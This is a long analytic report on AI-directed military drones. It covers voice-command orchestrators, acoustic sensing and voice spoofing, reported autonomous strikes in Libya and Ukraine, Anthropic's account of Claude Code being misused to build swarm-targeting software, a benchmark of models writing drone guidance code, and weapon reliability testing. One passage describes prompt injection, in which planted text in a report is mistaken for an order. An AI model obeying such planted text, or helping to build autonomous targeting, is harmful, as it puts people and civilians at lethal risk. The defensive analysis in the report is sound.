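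The contest was supposed to take six months, but the Pentagon has not announced a winner. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that on November 19, 2026, the Pentagon said only that it would publish the results after the challenge ended. So there are no public figures on how often the competing systems misunderstand an order or how many vehicles one person can manage with them.

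### One operator and many machines

A person still gives the orders under voice control, so it does not remove human oversight. But it makes it practical for one person to direct more machines, and that person then sees fewer of each machine's decisions. Someone flying a single drone watches its video and chooses every turn, while someone directing twenty through an orchestrator might approve the overall plan and then see only what the software reports.

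Suppose one operator controls several drones, each drone needs a decision every five minutes, and each decision takes 30 seconds. Ten drones would take up all of the operator's time. With twenty, half of the requests would go unanswered. The developers could make the drones wait, which might be fine for watching a coast, or let the software make more of the decisions. In combat, waiting could mean losing a drone or a target, so there would be pressure to let the software decide.

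The sponsors argue that plain language keeps command clear. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wants people to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" without clicking through menus or programming each vehicle. He says the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. Most people also speak faster than they type, and a soldier can hold a weapon and look for danger while talking. A commander who programs twelve routes by hand may make more mistakes than one who states a goal and checks a map.

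However, missing information is easier to see in a form than in a spoken command. A menu can block the launch of a patrol until somebody enters an end time, while an incomplete command can sound clear to the person who gave it. Strachan argues that small differences in phrasing could change what the machines do, and that large language models do not inherently understand international law, military rules on using force or when an action might escalate a conflict. He concludes that commanders would have to state any delegated authority explicitly and be able to revoke it, and that the software should not infer it.

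Under one of the contest's sample orders, vehicles must hold position, save their batteries and await instructions "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order doesn't define a threat or specify what the vehicles should do when one crosses. If the software alerts the operator and waits, a person still decides how to respond. If the vehicles are armed and have standing instructions to attack threats, the same order could lead them to attack a target that no person has chosen.

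Under the US directive, a weapon's category can depend on its orders. A recognition error or a misinterpretation by the language model could therefore make a semi-autonomous weapon autonomous, for example by turning "attack that tank" into "attack any tanks past the river". To guard against this, an orchestrator for armed vehicles would need to show the operator which targets its interpretation of the order covers before any launch.

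Some defence officials have a related worry. Several people told Manson that generative AI, which includes the language models behind chatbots, should only translate orders and should not control the drones' behaviour. That would keep a chatbot from steering a weapon, but translation errors could still cause harm. In the coast example, the drone entered the forbidden zone because of an error in the first step. Translation is safer if separate software rejects impossible or forbidden orders and a person checks the result.

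The limit will matter more as the contest moves on. Its later stages cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", which suggest an attack mission from start to finish. Days before the contest began, the Pentagon ran an apparently related experiment called Swarm Forge, in which a lead drone and three attack drones hit three simulated tanks within seconds. The narrator of the official video said the lead drone would identify what to hit. Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. The two accounts can both be true if the lead drone was only finding targets that the operator had already marked, but the video alone gives a very different impression of the operator's role.

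One operator can direct several machines without voice control. Janes describes a British demonstration in which operators inside a shipping container used software from Applied Intuition UK to direct one or more drone swarms. The drones had different jobs, with larger aircraft scouting and striking at up to about 80 kilometres and smaller ones working at much shorter ranges. Operators have to divide their attention among the machines whether they give orders by voice or another method.

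### Hearing as a sensor

Microphones can also help a machine detect what is happening around it. Recognising a type of sound is often easier than understanding speech. Software can learn the sound patterns of gunshots, engines and propellers, much as a vision system learns shapes. Ukraine, for example, uses a large network of microphones to detect attack drones by their engine noise and warn air defence crews.

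With two or more microphones, software can also estimate where a sound came from. Sound travels at about 340 metres a second. If two microphones are a metre apart and a bang reaches one of them 1.5 milliseconds before the other, the sound travelled about half a metre further to reach the second. The source is therefore about 30 degrees to one side of straight ahead, because the sine of the angle is 0.51 (340 × 0.0015 ÷ 1). A source behind the microphones could produce the same delay, so a working system needs more than two. Echoes from buildings can also distort the estimate.

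The direction of a gunshot does not show who fired or why. The shot might have come from an enemy soldier, a friendly one or a farmer scaring off a dog. It is sensible for a machine to turn a camera towards the sound automatically, but automatic return fire would be much harder to justify.

Speaker identification tries to work out who is talking. Like face recognition, it uses a neural network to turn a recording into a list of numbers, then compares that list with stored ones. An army could use it to stop an enemy from giving orders through a captured headset. Requiring a closer match would make this safer but might also lock out a commander who was hoarse, exhausted or shouting through a gas mask. Radios make identification harder by cutting out some of the frequencies that distinguish one voice from another. Even a correct match would not show that the speaker had the authority to give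 the order or was giving it freely.

Understanding a spoken surrender would be harder still, first because the machine has to pick up the words. A shout that measures 90 decibels at one metre would fall to about 50 decibels at 100 metres in open air. If a drone's rotors measured 80 decibels at its microphone, they would be 30 decibels louder than the shout, or a thousand times more powerful. Filtering and directional microphones could recover some of the speech, and a ground robot with its motor off would do much better. But a drone built around a camera may have no microphone.

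The software would then need to recognise the language and work out what the words meant in that situation. "Don't shoot" could come from a soldier giving up, a frightened civilian or an officer telling his own men to hold their fire. If one of five people in a trench shouts that he surrenders, the machine has to work out who spoke and whether he was speaking for all five.

A civilian's warning could be just as difficult to handle. If a woman shouted that there were children in the basement, the machine, even if it transcribed every word correctly, would still have to connect "the basement" with the building it was about to attack and treat the warning as a reason to stop. It probably could not check whether the warning was true. Enemy troops might play recordings of surrendering soldiers or crying children to protect themselves, and a developer worried about this might be tempted to make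 the weapon ignore all speech.

A more cautious design would pause an attack after any possible surrender or warning and contact a person. A mistaken pause might let an enemy escape, but continuing by mistake could kill someone who was surrendering. Pausing only works while the weapon has a link to that person or can safely wait for one, and a drone in its final dive may have less than a second left. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones, but they generally did so with gestures while an operator watched the video. There is no public evidence of a weapon that can understand a spoken surrender and break off its attack without human help.

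### Imitating a commander's voice

Software can now convincingly copy a person's voice from a short recording, sometimes only a few seconds long. Speeches and interviews by senior commanders provide plenty of material. An enemy who could get a fake voice into an orchestrator's audio channel might order drones to leave an area, ignore a threat or attack the wrong place. The same order given to a single pilot would misdirect one drone, but an orchestrator could pass it to the whole fleet.

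People can also be fooled, but they can use their wider knowledge to question an unlikely message. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian troops to lay down their arms. It had little apparent effect because it was crude and contradicted everything he had been saying. An orchestrator would need specific checks to reject an order that made no sense in the circumstances.

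Speaker identification gives only limited protection against imitated voices, because a good imitation reproduces many of the features the software compares. Other programs look for traces of artificial speech, but they may miss the output of a voice generator that was not in their training data, which is another example of distribution shift. A poor radio connection can also hide these traces.

A fixed password would not solve the problem either. Strachan opens with a fictional scene in which an officer authorises an underwater strike by reading out a name and three digits. Anyone who recorded that code could replay it later, unless the system accepted each code only once.

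Checking the device as well as the voice would be safer. Encrypted radios can use secret digital keys to show that a message came from an approved device and that nobody changed it on the way. This would block a fake broadcast from an outsider's transmitter, but not an order spoken into a captured headset that was still logged in. For orders involving weapons, the system could also require a fresh code or confirmation from a second person on another channel.

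An attacker might not need to imitate anyone. Strachan also warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model processes. If an orchestrator used the same model to read incoming reports and interpret orders, the model could mistake a sentence planted in a report for a command. Voice checks would not catch it because the sentence would not come through a microphone. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping reports separate from orders and having other software check every command against the operator's permissions.

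## What happened when drones chose their own targets in combat?

Jamming gives armed forces a strong reason to use drones that can choose a target without contact with an operator. Since 2020, UN experts, Ukrainian officials and a drone maker have described attacks in which drones reportedly did so. The evidence ranges from software recovered from wreckage to one businessman's account of a test. The reports also differ in how much people had decided before launch.

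### Why jamming makes autonomy attractive

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a drone's receiver uses, which drowns out the pilot's commands. The jammer usually has the advantage because it is closer to the drone than the pilot is, and a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 5 kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 100 metres away, the jammer is 50 times closer, so its signal is 2,500 times stronger at the drone. Pilots can change frequency or relay their signal through another drone, but the jammer's advantage grows as the drone approaches whatever the jammer protects. Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal at the end of a low flight.

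Terminal guidance solves part of this problem. The news site WhoWhatWhy describes a test in which the operator took back control just before the drone hit an old Lada, to save the car for the next test. In combat, a jammer might prevent the operator from calling off the attack, but the drone would still be diving at the car a person had chosen.

The operator still needs a working link for long enough to find a target. If jamming cuts off the video two kilometres away, the operator cannot select a target for the tracking software to follow. The crew can accept the loss of the drone, use a fibre-optic cable instead of radio, or load the drone with software that recognises a type of target and let it search. A drone that searches alone does not need to transmit, so defenders cannot detect it by listening for radio signals.

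According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the Russian V2U attack drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for mobile phone networks. Those it intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication, so there was no control link to jam.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that drones without a link to an operator may leave no video feed or operator's log. Investigators then have to rely on wreckage, witnesses and the word of whoever launched the drone.

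### The reported cases

Radar-seeking munitions and sea mines have selected their own targets for decades. The cases in the table involve small drones that reportedly used onboard software, usually with a camera, to choose what to attack.

| Case | What people had decided | What the drone reportedly chose | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | To attack a retreating force | Possibly which troops or vehicles to hit | A UN panel's report, with no details of a particular autonomous strike |
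| Near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, about 2024 | The area to search | Which people and vehicles to hit | A drone maker's account |
| V2U drones in Ukraine, 2025 | A planned mission | To leave the mission and attack vehicles and people | Wreckage and the drones' behaviour |
| Crimea, 2026 | Not public | Which targets to hit | A former minister's statement |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Which petrol station to attack | Which part of it to hit | Wreckage, stored images and software |

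### Libya, 2020

The Libyan case became famous even though the evidence for it is thin. In 2020, forces of the UN-recognised government in Tripoli used Turkish drones against the retreating troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya described the campaign in a March 2021 report. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM that dives into its target and explodes.

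The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon system. It said operators had programmed such weapons to attack without a data connection, which gave them a "fire, forget and find" capability. Many journalists took this to mean that a drone had hunted down and killed people on its own.

The panel made a weaker claim. It said that piloted combat drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had attacked the convoys and troops, without establishing which weapon carried out which attack. It also called the attacks remote engagements, which could mean an operator was directing them. The passage on the Kargu-2 gave no date, place or victim for an autonomous strike. STM's chief executive said later in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

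His company had an obvious interest in saying so, and the panel may have had information that it did not publish. But the public record shows only that a force in Libya had a drone that may have been able to choose its own targets, and that the force may have used it that way.

### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar

The claim about Ukraine is more specific, but nearly all of it comes from one Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, two towns in eastern Ukraine. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that he was speaking at a Ukrainian embassy press event. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates the New Scientist article to June 10, 2026, and the test to two years earlier.

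According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, the ten drones were programmed to fly 3 to 5 kilometres in about 10 minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which software searched for targets without help. Kokhanovskyy said "whatever is found there, in this particular area, will be dead", and claimed that the drones had killed several Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck.

If his account is accurate, this is the clearest case of a machine choosing human targets, since the software chose whom to attack within an area that people had selected. The quotation also suggests that the software did little to distinguish soldiers from anyone else, so civilians' safety would have depended almost entirely on the choice of area. Some civilians were still living in Chasiv Yar in 2024. Even if the operators had checked the area before launch, somebody could have walked into it during the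 ten-minute flight.

However, according to AI Directory, a website that summarises news about AI, there was no live video or other direct recording of what the drones hit. People later inspected the area with piloted drones and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the team concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. That is a reasonable guess, but artillery and ordinary drones were also killing soldiers on this part of the front. Without pictures from just before the attack, the bodies do not show which weapon killed the soldiers or whether they died that day.

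Kokhanovskyy works in an industry that could profit from a reputation for advanced weapons. But his story is awkward for Ukraine, which officially says it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without a person. Small Wars Journal reports that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably never will. A Ukrainian commander told New Scientist that his unit used only semi-autonomous tools, with a person picking the target, but another unit could still have run the test.

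### The V2U and the tests in Crimea

CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists found that recovered V2Us had enough onboard computing power to recognise objects, and that later ones had no equipment for an operator to control them. CSIS adds that Russia kept developing the drone despite civilian casualties.

In one reported case in May 2025, seven V2U drones left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS treats this as evidence that the drones selected their own targets and acted as a group. It suggests that the drones may have recognised one another by markings on their wings, but says it cannot confirm this.

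The timing of the attack weakens the case somewhat, because it came before Ukraine intercepted the June and July V2Us, which still had modems. If the seven drones had modems too, an operator might have noticed the vehicles on video and redirected them. The drones from October and November are better evidence of autonomy, because they had no modem and nobody could have steered them by radio after launch. But the missing modem shows only that a person was not in control. Investigators would need the software or a record of the flight to show how the drone picked its target.

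Ukraine has said more about its enemy's autonomous drones than about its own. Meduza's *NYT*, which summarises a New York Times investigation published in August 2026, cites former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets independently. His claim is more credible than an accusation against an enemy because he is a fairly senior source and was describing his own country's weapons. But the account does not name the drones, describe their targets or give their hit rate. The tests may involve drones like those the Azov corps uses against supply vehicles, but with no person making the final decision.

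Meduza says there have been no reports of deaths from these tests, but that is weak evidence that the tests have not killed anyone. A drone with no link cannot send back video of its attack, and people on the ground would have trouble telling whether a pilot had been flying it.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian fixed-wing drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a large Ukrainian city near the front, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on August 24 that Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators believed the drone had been operating autonomously.

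The drone was a Molniya, a cheap model built from foam and plywood that Russia uses in large numbers. According to CSIS, the operator of an ordinary Molniya chooses the target on video, and terminal guidance can then finish the attack.

The version used in Zaporizhzhia reportedly had no operator at that stage. According to the Ukrainian experts, a person programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. As it approached, the software was supposed to recognise an object there, such as a propane tank, and steer into it.

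#### The evidence from the wreckage

Meduza says that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. It is therefore very unlikely that a pilot was controlling it by radio. A drone flown through a fibre-optic cable would also need no antenna, but neither Meduza nor The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) mentions a cable.

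A drone that flew without a pilot may not have selected its own target, because many long-range drones fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch and have no control link on the way. Stronger evidence that software selected targets came from small Nvidia computers, which cost a few hundred dollars each. Ukrainian experts said that one of them was not encrypted, so they could read it. They found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use for visual navigation, and code that showed which kinds of object the system had been trained to recognise and attack.

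Such code could reveal a good deal, even though a neural network is mostly a long list of numbers that nobody can read as rules. The software around the network usually names the categories the network can report and contains instructions for what to do when it reports one. An expert could therefore learn that the drone was meant to steer towards a tank. Measuring how often the software mistook other things for tanks would require testing it on many images.

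It is less clear which drone the computer came from. Meduza attributes the unencrypted computer to "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", although several drones struck the city. The Insider says experts found the computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters two largely intact wrecks, and the reporters photographed the computer in each. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. That drone was probably the same type, since it flew with similar drones and none of them was transmitting, but the public evidence about its software may be indirect.

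Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its product. It denied selling the computers in Russia but said they were widely available from resellers. Its confirmation supports the account of the hardware, but the interpretation of the code comes only from Ukrainian experts. No one outside Ukraine appears to have published a separate analysis.

Ukraine said it had found similar wrecks before July 6 and that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Damage or a missing part could explain one wreck more easily than several. The evidence is strong that Russia built drones to choose the final target by themselves, and somewhat weaker that this drone did so.

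#### How the three people died

The drone appears to have missed its target. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) says that it struck a wall and exploded before reaching its target, scattering shrapnel. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) says that it crashed into a wall and that its remains killed the three civilians. The Insider says that it failed to get round a building near the petrol station and that the blast killed the civilians.

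These accounts are compatible if the "remains" were fragments thrown out by the explosion. But all three outlets were retelling the New York Times article, so their accounts are not independent confirmation.

The published details do not show whether the software had found a propane tank. Hitting a tank would have been some evidence that it had, but the drone hit a wall on the way. It could have been steering towards a tank behind the building or flying towards stored coordinates. In either case, there is no indication that the software selected any of the three people as a target.

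Most of the danger probably came from a person's decision to send explosives to a petrol station in a city, where customers and staff were likely to be present. A direct hit on a propane tank might have killed more people than the collision did. A pilot with live video could have noticed the building or the people and turned away, but one determined to attack the station might have flown round the building and hit the tank.

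#### Whether it was "fully autonomous"

Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reported that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted with no human in the loop. That description fits the flight because nobody could approve or stop the final attack, but it is less accurate if it suggests that the machine chose to attack a petrol station.

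Under the US directive, the drone's classification depends on what counts as the target. If the operator selected the whole petrol station, the drone resembles a semi-autonomous weapon that chooses its aim point. If the target was a propane tank, the software selected it from a general category, so the weapon is autonomous. The second reading also fits the ICRC's idea of a target profile. The quadcopters that Kokhanovskyy described would be autonomous on either reading, because nobody had chosen a particular target in the area.

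Claims that the attack was a "first" also need care. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, quoted by The Insider, called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system caused civilian deaths. CNN Brasil's headline summary drops "Russian" and "civilian", describing the first deaths from equipment operated by AI. If Kokhanovskyy is right, Ukrainian drones had killed soldiers two years earlier. According to CSIS, the V2U had also caused civilian casualties, though "casualties" can mean injuries. For more than a century, mines, which the ICRC counts as autonomous weapons, have killed people without a human decision at the time.

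### A freelance team and its swarm software

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a Russian group had used its Claude models to work on a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reports that the group wrote and tested its software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said the system was designed to select targets, including people, and trigger an explosion without human involvement.

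The developers repeatedly used a location in Ukraine's Donetsk region as a demonstration target. The Insider's account describes software development and simulation but no actual flight or attack, so the project does not belong with the combat cases. Anthropic blocked the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards.

Anthropic concluded that the group was a small, specialised team of freelancers who took civilian and military contracts. Its members appeared to have ties to a regional university and a federal research centre. The developers said they were receiving money from Russia's Defence Ministry and two other state-backed bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. Eight of the nine accounts linked to the group were used only for freelance work unrelated to weapons, which shows why such projects can be hard to detect.

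The case suggests that a small team can now attempt software that previously needed a larger group of specialists. It does not show that a beginner could, because the team apparently had technical training, access to battlefield footage and enough experience to win contracts. It is unclear how much of the software worked, or how far the team would have got without Claude.

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the swarm was one of six conventional weapons projects for which people used Claude to write software. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers and test-fired a guided rocket, but the test appears to have failed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable the company had found, not as typical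 misuse, so they are not evidence of how often people attempt such projects.

In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), Anthropic had its AI models write software to guide a simulated drone into a vehicle, with a limited number of practice flights. Claude Opus 5, the best model on this task, hit a brightly coloured parked car in 80% of flights. Its hit rate fell to 47% when the vehicle was moving at normal road speed, and to 8% when the vehicle was harder to distinguish from its surroundings. None of the models could consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys nearby.

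Across all nine settings, Opus 5 hit the vehicle in 20% of flights. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, hit it in 1.6%. That gap may narrow, which matters because a company can block accounts on its own service but cannot withdraw a model that people have already copied.

The vehicle was already marked in the first image the software received, so the test measured terminal guidance. A model that did well might still be unable to write software that finds a lawful target. The test also took place entirely in simulation. A team with working code would still need aircraft, explosives and flight tests, and Anthropic says access to materials and manufacturing equipment remains an important constraint.

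### How common autonomous strikes are

Nobody has published a reliable count of strikes in which a drone chose its own target, but they appear to be a very small share of the total. Meduza reports that Russia and Ukraine have used machine vision on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target. Anthropic describes current Ukrainian attack drones the same way.

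The known cases involved about 23 drones: ten in Kokhanovskyy's test, seven in the V2U attack and about six in the Zaporizhzhia group. CSIS cites about 2,200 launches of a single Russian model, the Molniya-2, in September 2025. Even if all 23 drones chose their own targets, they would equal only about 1% of that month's Molniya-2 launches.

This comparison gives a rough minimum because it leaves out the Crimean tests, the other Russian tests since May and any attack that nobody recognised as autonomous. If Russia had secretly launched ten autonomous Molniyas a day, that would be about 300 a month, or roughly one for every seven Molniya-2 launches at the September rate. Use on that scale seems unlikely, given how few wrecks Ukraine has described, but the public evidence cannot rule it out. Even 300 a month would be a small part of a war in which Ukraine alone bought nearly two million drones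 in 2024.

Figures for "AI drones" are of little use for counting drones that chose their own targets, because they usually include drones with only terminal guidance. For example, Charter 97's *NYT* (2026) reports that forces at the front are increasingly using drones that can attack "without human intervention at the final stage". Such a drone may be following a vehicle that an operator picked a few seconds earlier. A defence source's statement that most Hornet strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting also does not establish whether the drone or an operator chose the target.

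The type of aircraft does not show whether a strike was autonomous either. Russia's ordinary and autonomous Molniyas look much alike, and the ordinary ones already carry a camera and guidance software. To count autonomous strikes, investigators would need to know whether an operator locked on to the target before the final dive, and the unit that launched the drone usually holds that information.

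## How reliable are such machines, and how much does a human supervisor add?

A successful strike or delivery shows that a machine can do a job in that day's conditions. Before letting the machine work unsupervised, an armed force also needs to know how often it fails, how serious the failures are, and whether either will change when the enemy adapts. The ICRC's 2019 report distinguishes reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how well its users can foresee what it will do in a particular situation). A sea mine may be very reliable, because it explodes whenever a ship comes close enough, but the people who laid it cannot predict which ship that will be.

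### An illustration with four steps

Suppose a drone has to find a vehicle, classify it, follow it and steer into it, and each step succeeds 95% of the time. If a failure in one step doesn't change the chance of failure in another, all four steps succeed in about 81% of missions (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Almost one mission in five fails, although any single step would succeed in 19 of 20 demonstrations. With ten steps, only about 60% of missions would succeed.

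In practice, errors are often linked. Fog, for example, can make a vehicle harder to find, classify and follow. The drone would succeed on 95% of missions if all the failures fell on the same few missions, but on only 80% if no two fell on the same mission. Linked errors therefore raise the average success rate, but a commander who sends 50 drones into fog could lose most of them at once.

The calculation also counts a wasted mission and an attack on a bus as equal failures. An armed force would need a separate failure rate for each kind of error, and the worst errors may be so rare that few tests reveal them.

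### An illustration with 3,000 trials

Suppose testers want to show that a drone attacks the wrong object in fewer than one in 1,000 uses. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without an error would be 0.999^*n*. That chance falls to 5% at 2,995 trials, and it would be even lower if the true rate were higher. After about 3,000 trials without an error, the testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000.

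| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If one trial fails, the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 rises to about 4,700. By the same method, a video of 20 successes in a row would not rule out a failure rate of 13%.

Because of distribution shift, the trials must also match real use, with the same mix of weather, targets, bystanders and jamming.

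### Enemies, updates and groups

The calculation treats each trial as a random sample of the situations the machine will face, but an enemy chooses situations on purpose. Suppose the drone fails only when a truck carries an unusual load, which happens in one trial out of 10,000. It would probably get through 3,000 trials without a failure. If the enemy discovered the weakness and put such loads on half its trucks, the drone would fail half the time.

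Testers can look for such weaknesses with a red team, a group that tries to defeat the machine, as the US Marines did with the cardboard box. The useful results are how long the team took to find a trick that works repeatedly and how much it had to know about the software. A red team can't prove that no weaknesses remain. A real enemy has more time, watches the machine in combat and may capture one intact, so testing has to continue throughout the war.

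Developers usually respond to a new trick by updating the software, and the 3,000 trials then apply only to the old version. Even a small change can have a large effect. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment with software that recommends military actions, adjusting one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. A careless adjustment could presumably lower it as much. A team that updated its software every two weeks would need more than 200 successful trials a day to repeat the full test each time. Developers can rerun thousands of old tests in simulation overnight, but a simulation includes only the conditions that somebody thought to include.

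Machines with the same software tend to make the same mistakes, so flying 100 drones through the same smoke is closer to one trial than to 100. Machines in a group can also affect one another in ways that tests of a single machine would never reveal, and a group of 20 contains 190 pairs that could interact. If each drone treated another's attack as evidence that a target was hostile, one mistaken attack could lead the whole group to attack. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) calls such unplanned results emergent behaviour and warns that in software for managing a battle they could lead to inaccurate targeting.

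### Stopping a machine without a link

Once a drone is out of radio contact, the people who launched it cannot call it back, even if they learn that a ceasefire has begun or that the convoy they reported is a line of buses. Developers can only program it to end the mission by itself under certain conditions, such as reaching a time limit, reaching a boundary or losing the link.

A time limit restricts how long the drone can keep following an outdated order. The limit might be ten minutes for a short-range drone but weeks for an underwater vehicle on a long patrol. A geographic boundary works only if the machine knows where it is, and an enemy who jams the control link may also be jamming satellite positioning. The most cautious rule would be to turn back whenever the link fails, but that would let an enemy stop every attack by jamming the link. Armed forces that face heavy jamming therefore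 have the strongest reason to reject this rule, even though it would best preserve human control.

A drone could listen for a recall signal without transmitting anything that would reveal its position. An enemy could still jam the signal, or recall the whole fleet with a fake one if the drones didn't check that signals were genuine.

A machine must also be able to stop safely. The ICRC found that civilian standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for human intervention and for switching the machine off or making it fail safely. A factory robot can stop where it is, but a drone carrying explosives has to come down somewhere. If its disarming mechanism worked 99% of the time, 1,000 lost drones would leave about ten live warheads on the ground.

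### Missing records

Armed forces could learn from failures in combat if they had records of them. After an American Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003, a Royal Air Force board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Yet the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of that year's Patriot incidents.

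A small attack drone without a link usually leaves much less evidence, because the explosion can destroy its camera and computer. To explain a mistaken strike, investigators would want the last images, the labels and scores the software gave them, the software version and the orders entered before launch. The unit can keep records of the software version and the orders at its base. The drone could preserve the rest by sending a short message before impact or carrying a toughened memory chip, or a second drone could film the attack. Each method has a military drawback. For example, a transmission can give away the drone's position, and a captured chip can help the enemy understand the software.

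Even a complete record might show only that the software gave a bus a score of 0.93 for being a truck, not why. But developers could at least test the next version on the same image.

Missing records also make failure rates hard to calculate. If a unit launches 100 drones, confirms 40 hits on the right targets and never finds out what happened to the other 60, its success rate could be anything from 40% to 100%. The unit also wouldn't know how many of the 60 hit the wrong target.

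### The Patriot shootings of 2003

A human supervisor could in principle catch the errors that testing misses. The Patriot, a US Army air defence system, is a useful test of that idea because its trained crews could intervene. It fires only if an operator approves when in semi-automatic mode, and fires unless an operator stops it when in automatic mode.

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence considered the computer's criteria, which covered many such missiles from around the world, too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado should have identified itself by answering an automatic radio query, but its equipment had a fault that the crew did not know about. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second,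 simpler kind of query. It also had only a limited picture of other air traffic, because its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system. They followed the rules for self-defence and fired, killing both men in the Tornado. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

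Commanders then tried to add a second human check. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for decades, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made them ready. Radar interference later produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the system was still in automatic mode, so one launcher fired at once. The missile, searching with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

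The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, so the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units potentially had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes this as a problem of false positives, like the search for one face in a crowd.

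The failure rate therefore depends heavily on whether it is calculated per sortie or per engagement. Two mistaken shootings in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but two in 11 engagements is 18%. The first figure is more relevant to a pilot deciding whether it is safe to fly, and the second to an operator whose screen shows an incoming missile.

People were in charge in both cases. The first crew lacked the information to recognise the mistake, and the officer in the second misunderstood or forgot what his order would do. Hawley quotes an American general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

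The US Army later added more oversight of decisions to fire and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests of Patriot software upgrades, especially when events did not follow the script. The organisation operating the system also matters. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and finds that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways.

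### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. An operator may act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite: rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it.

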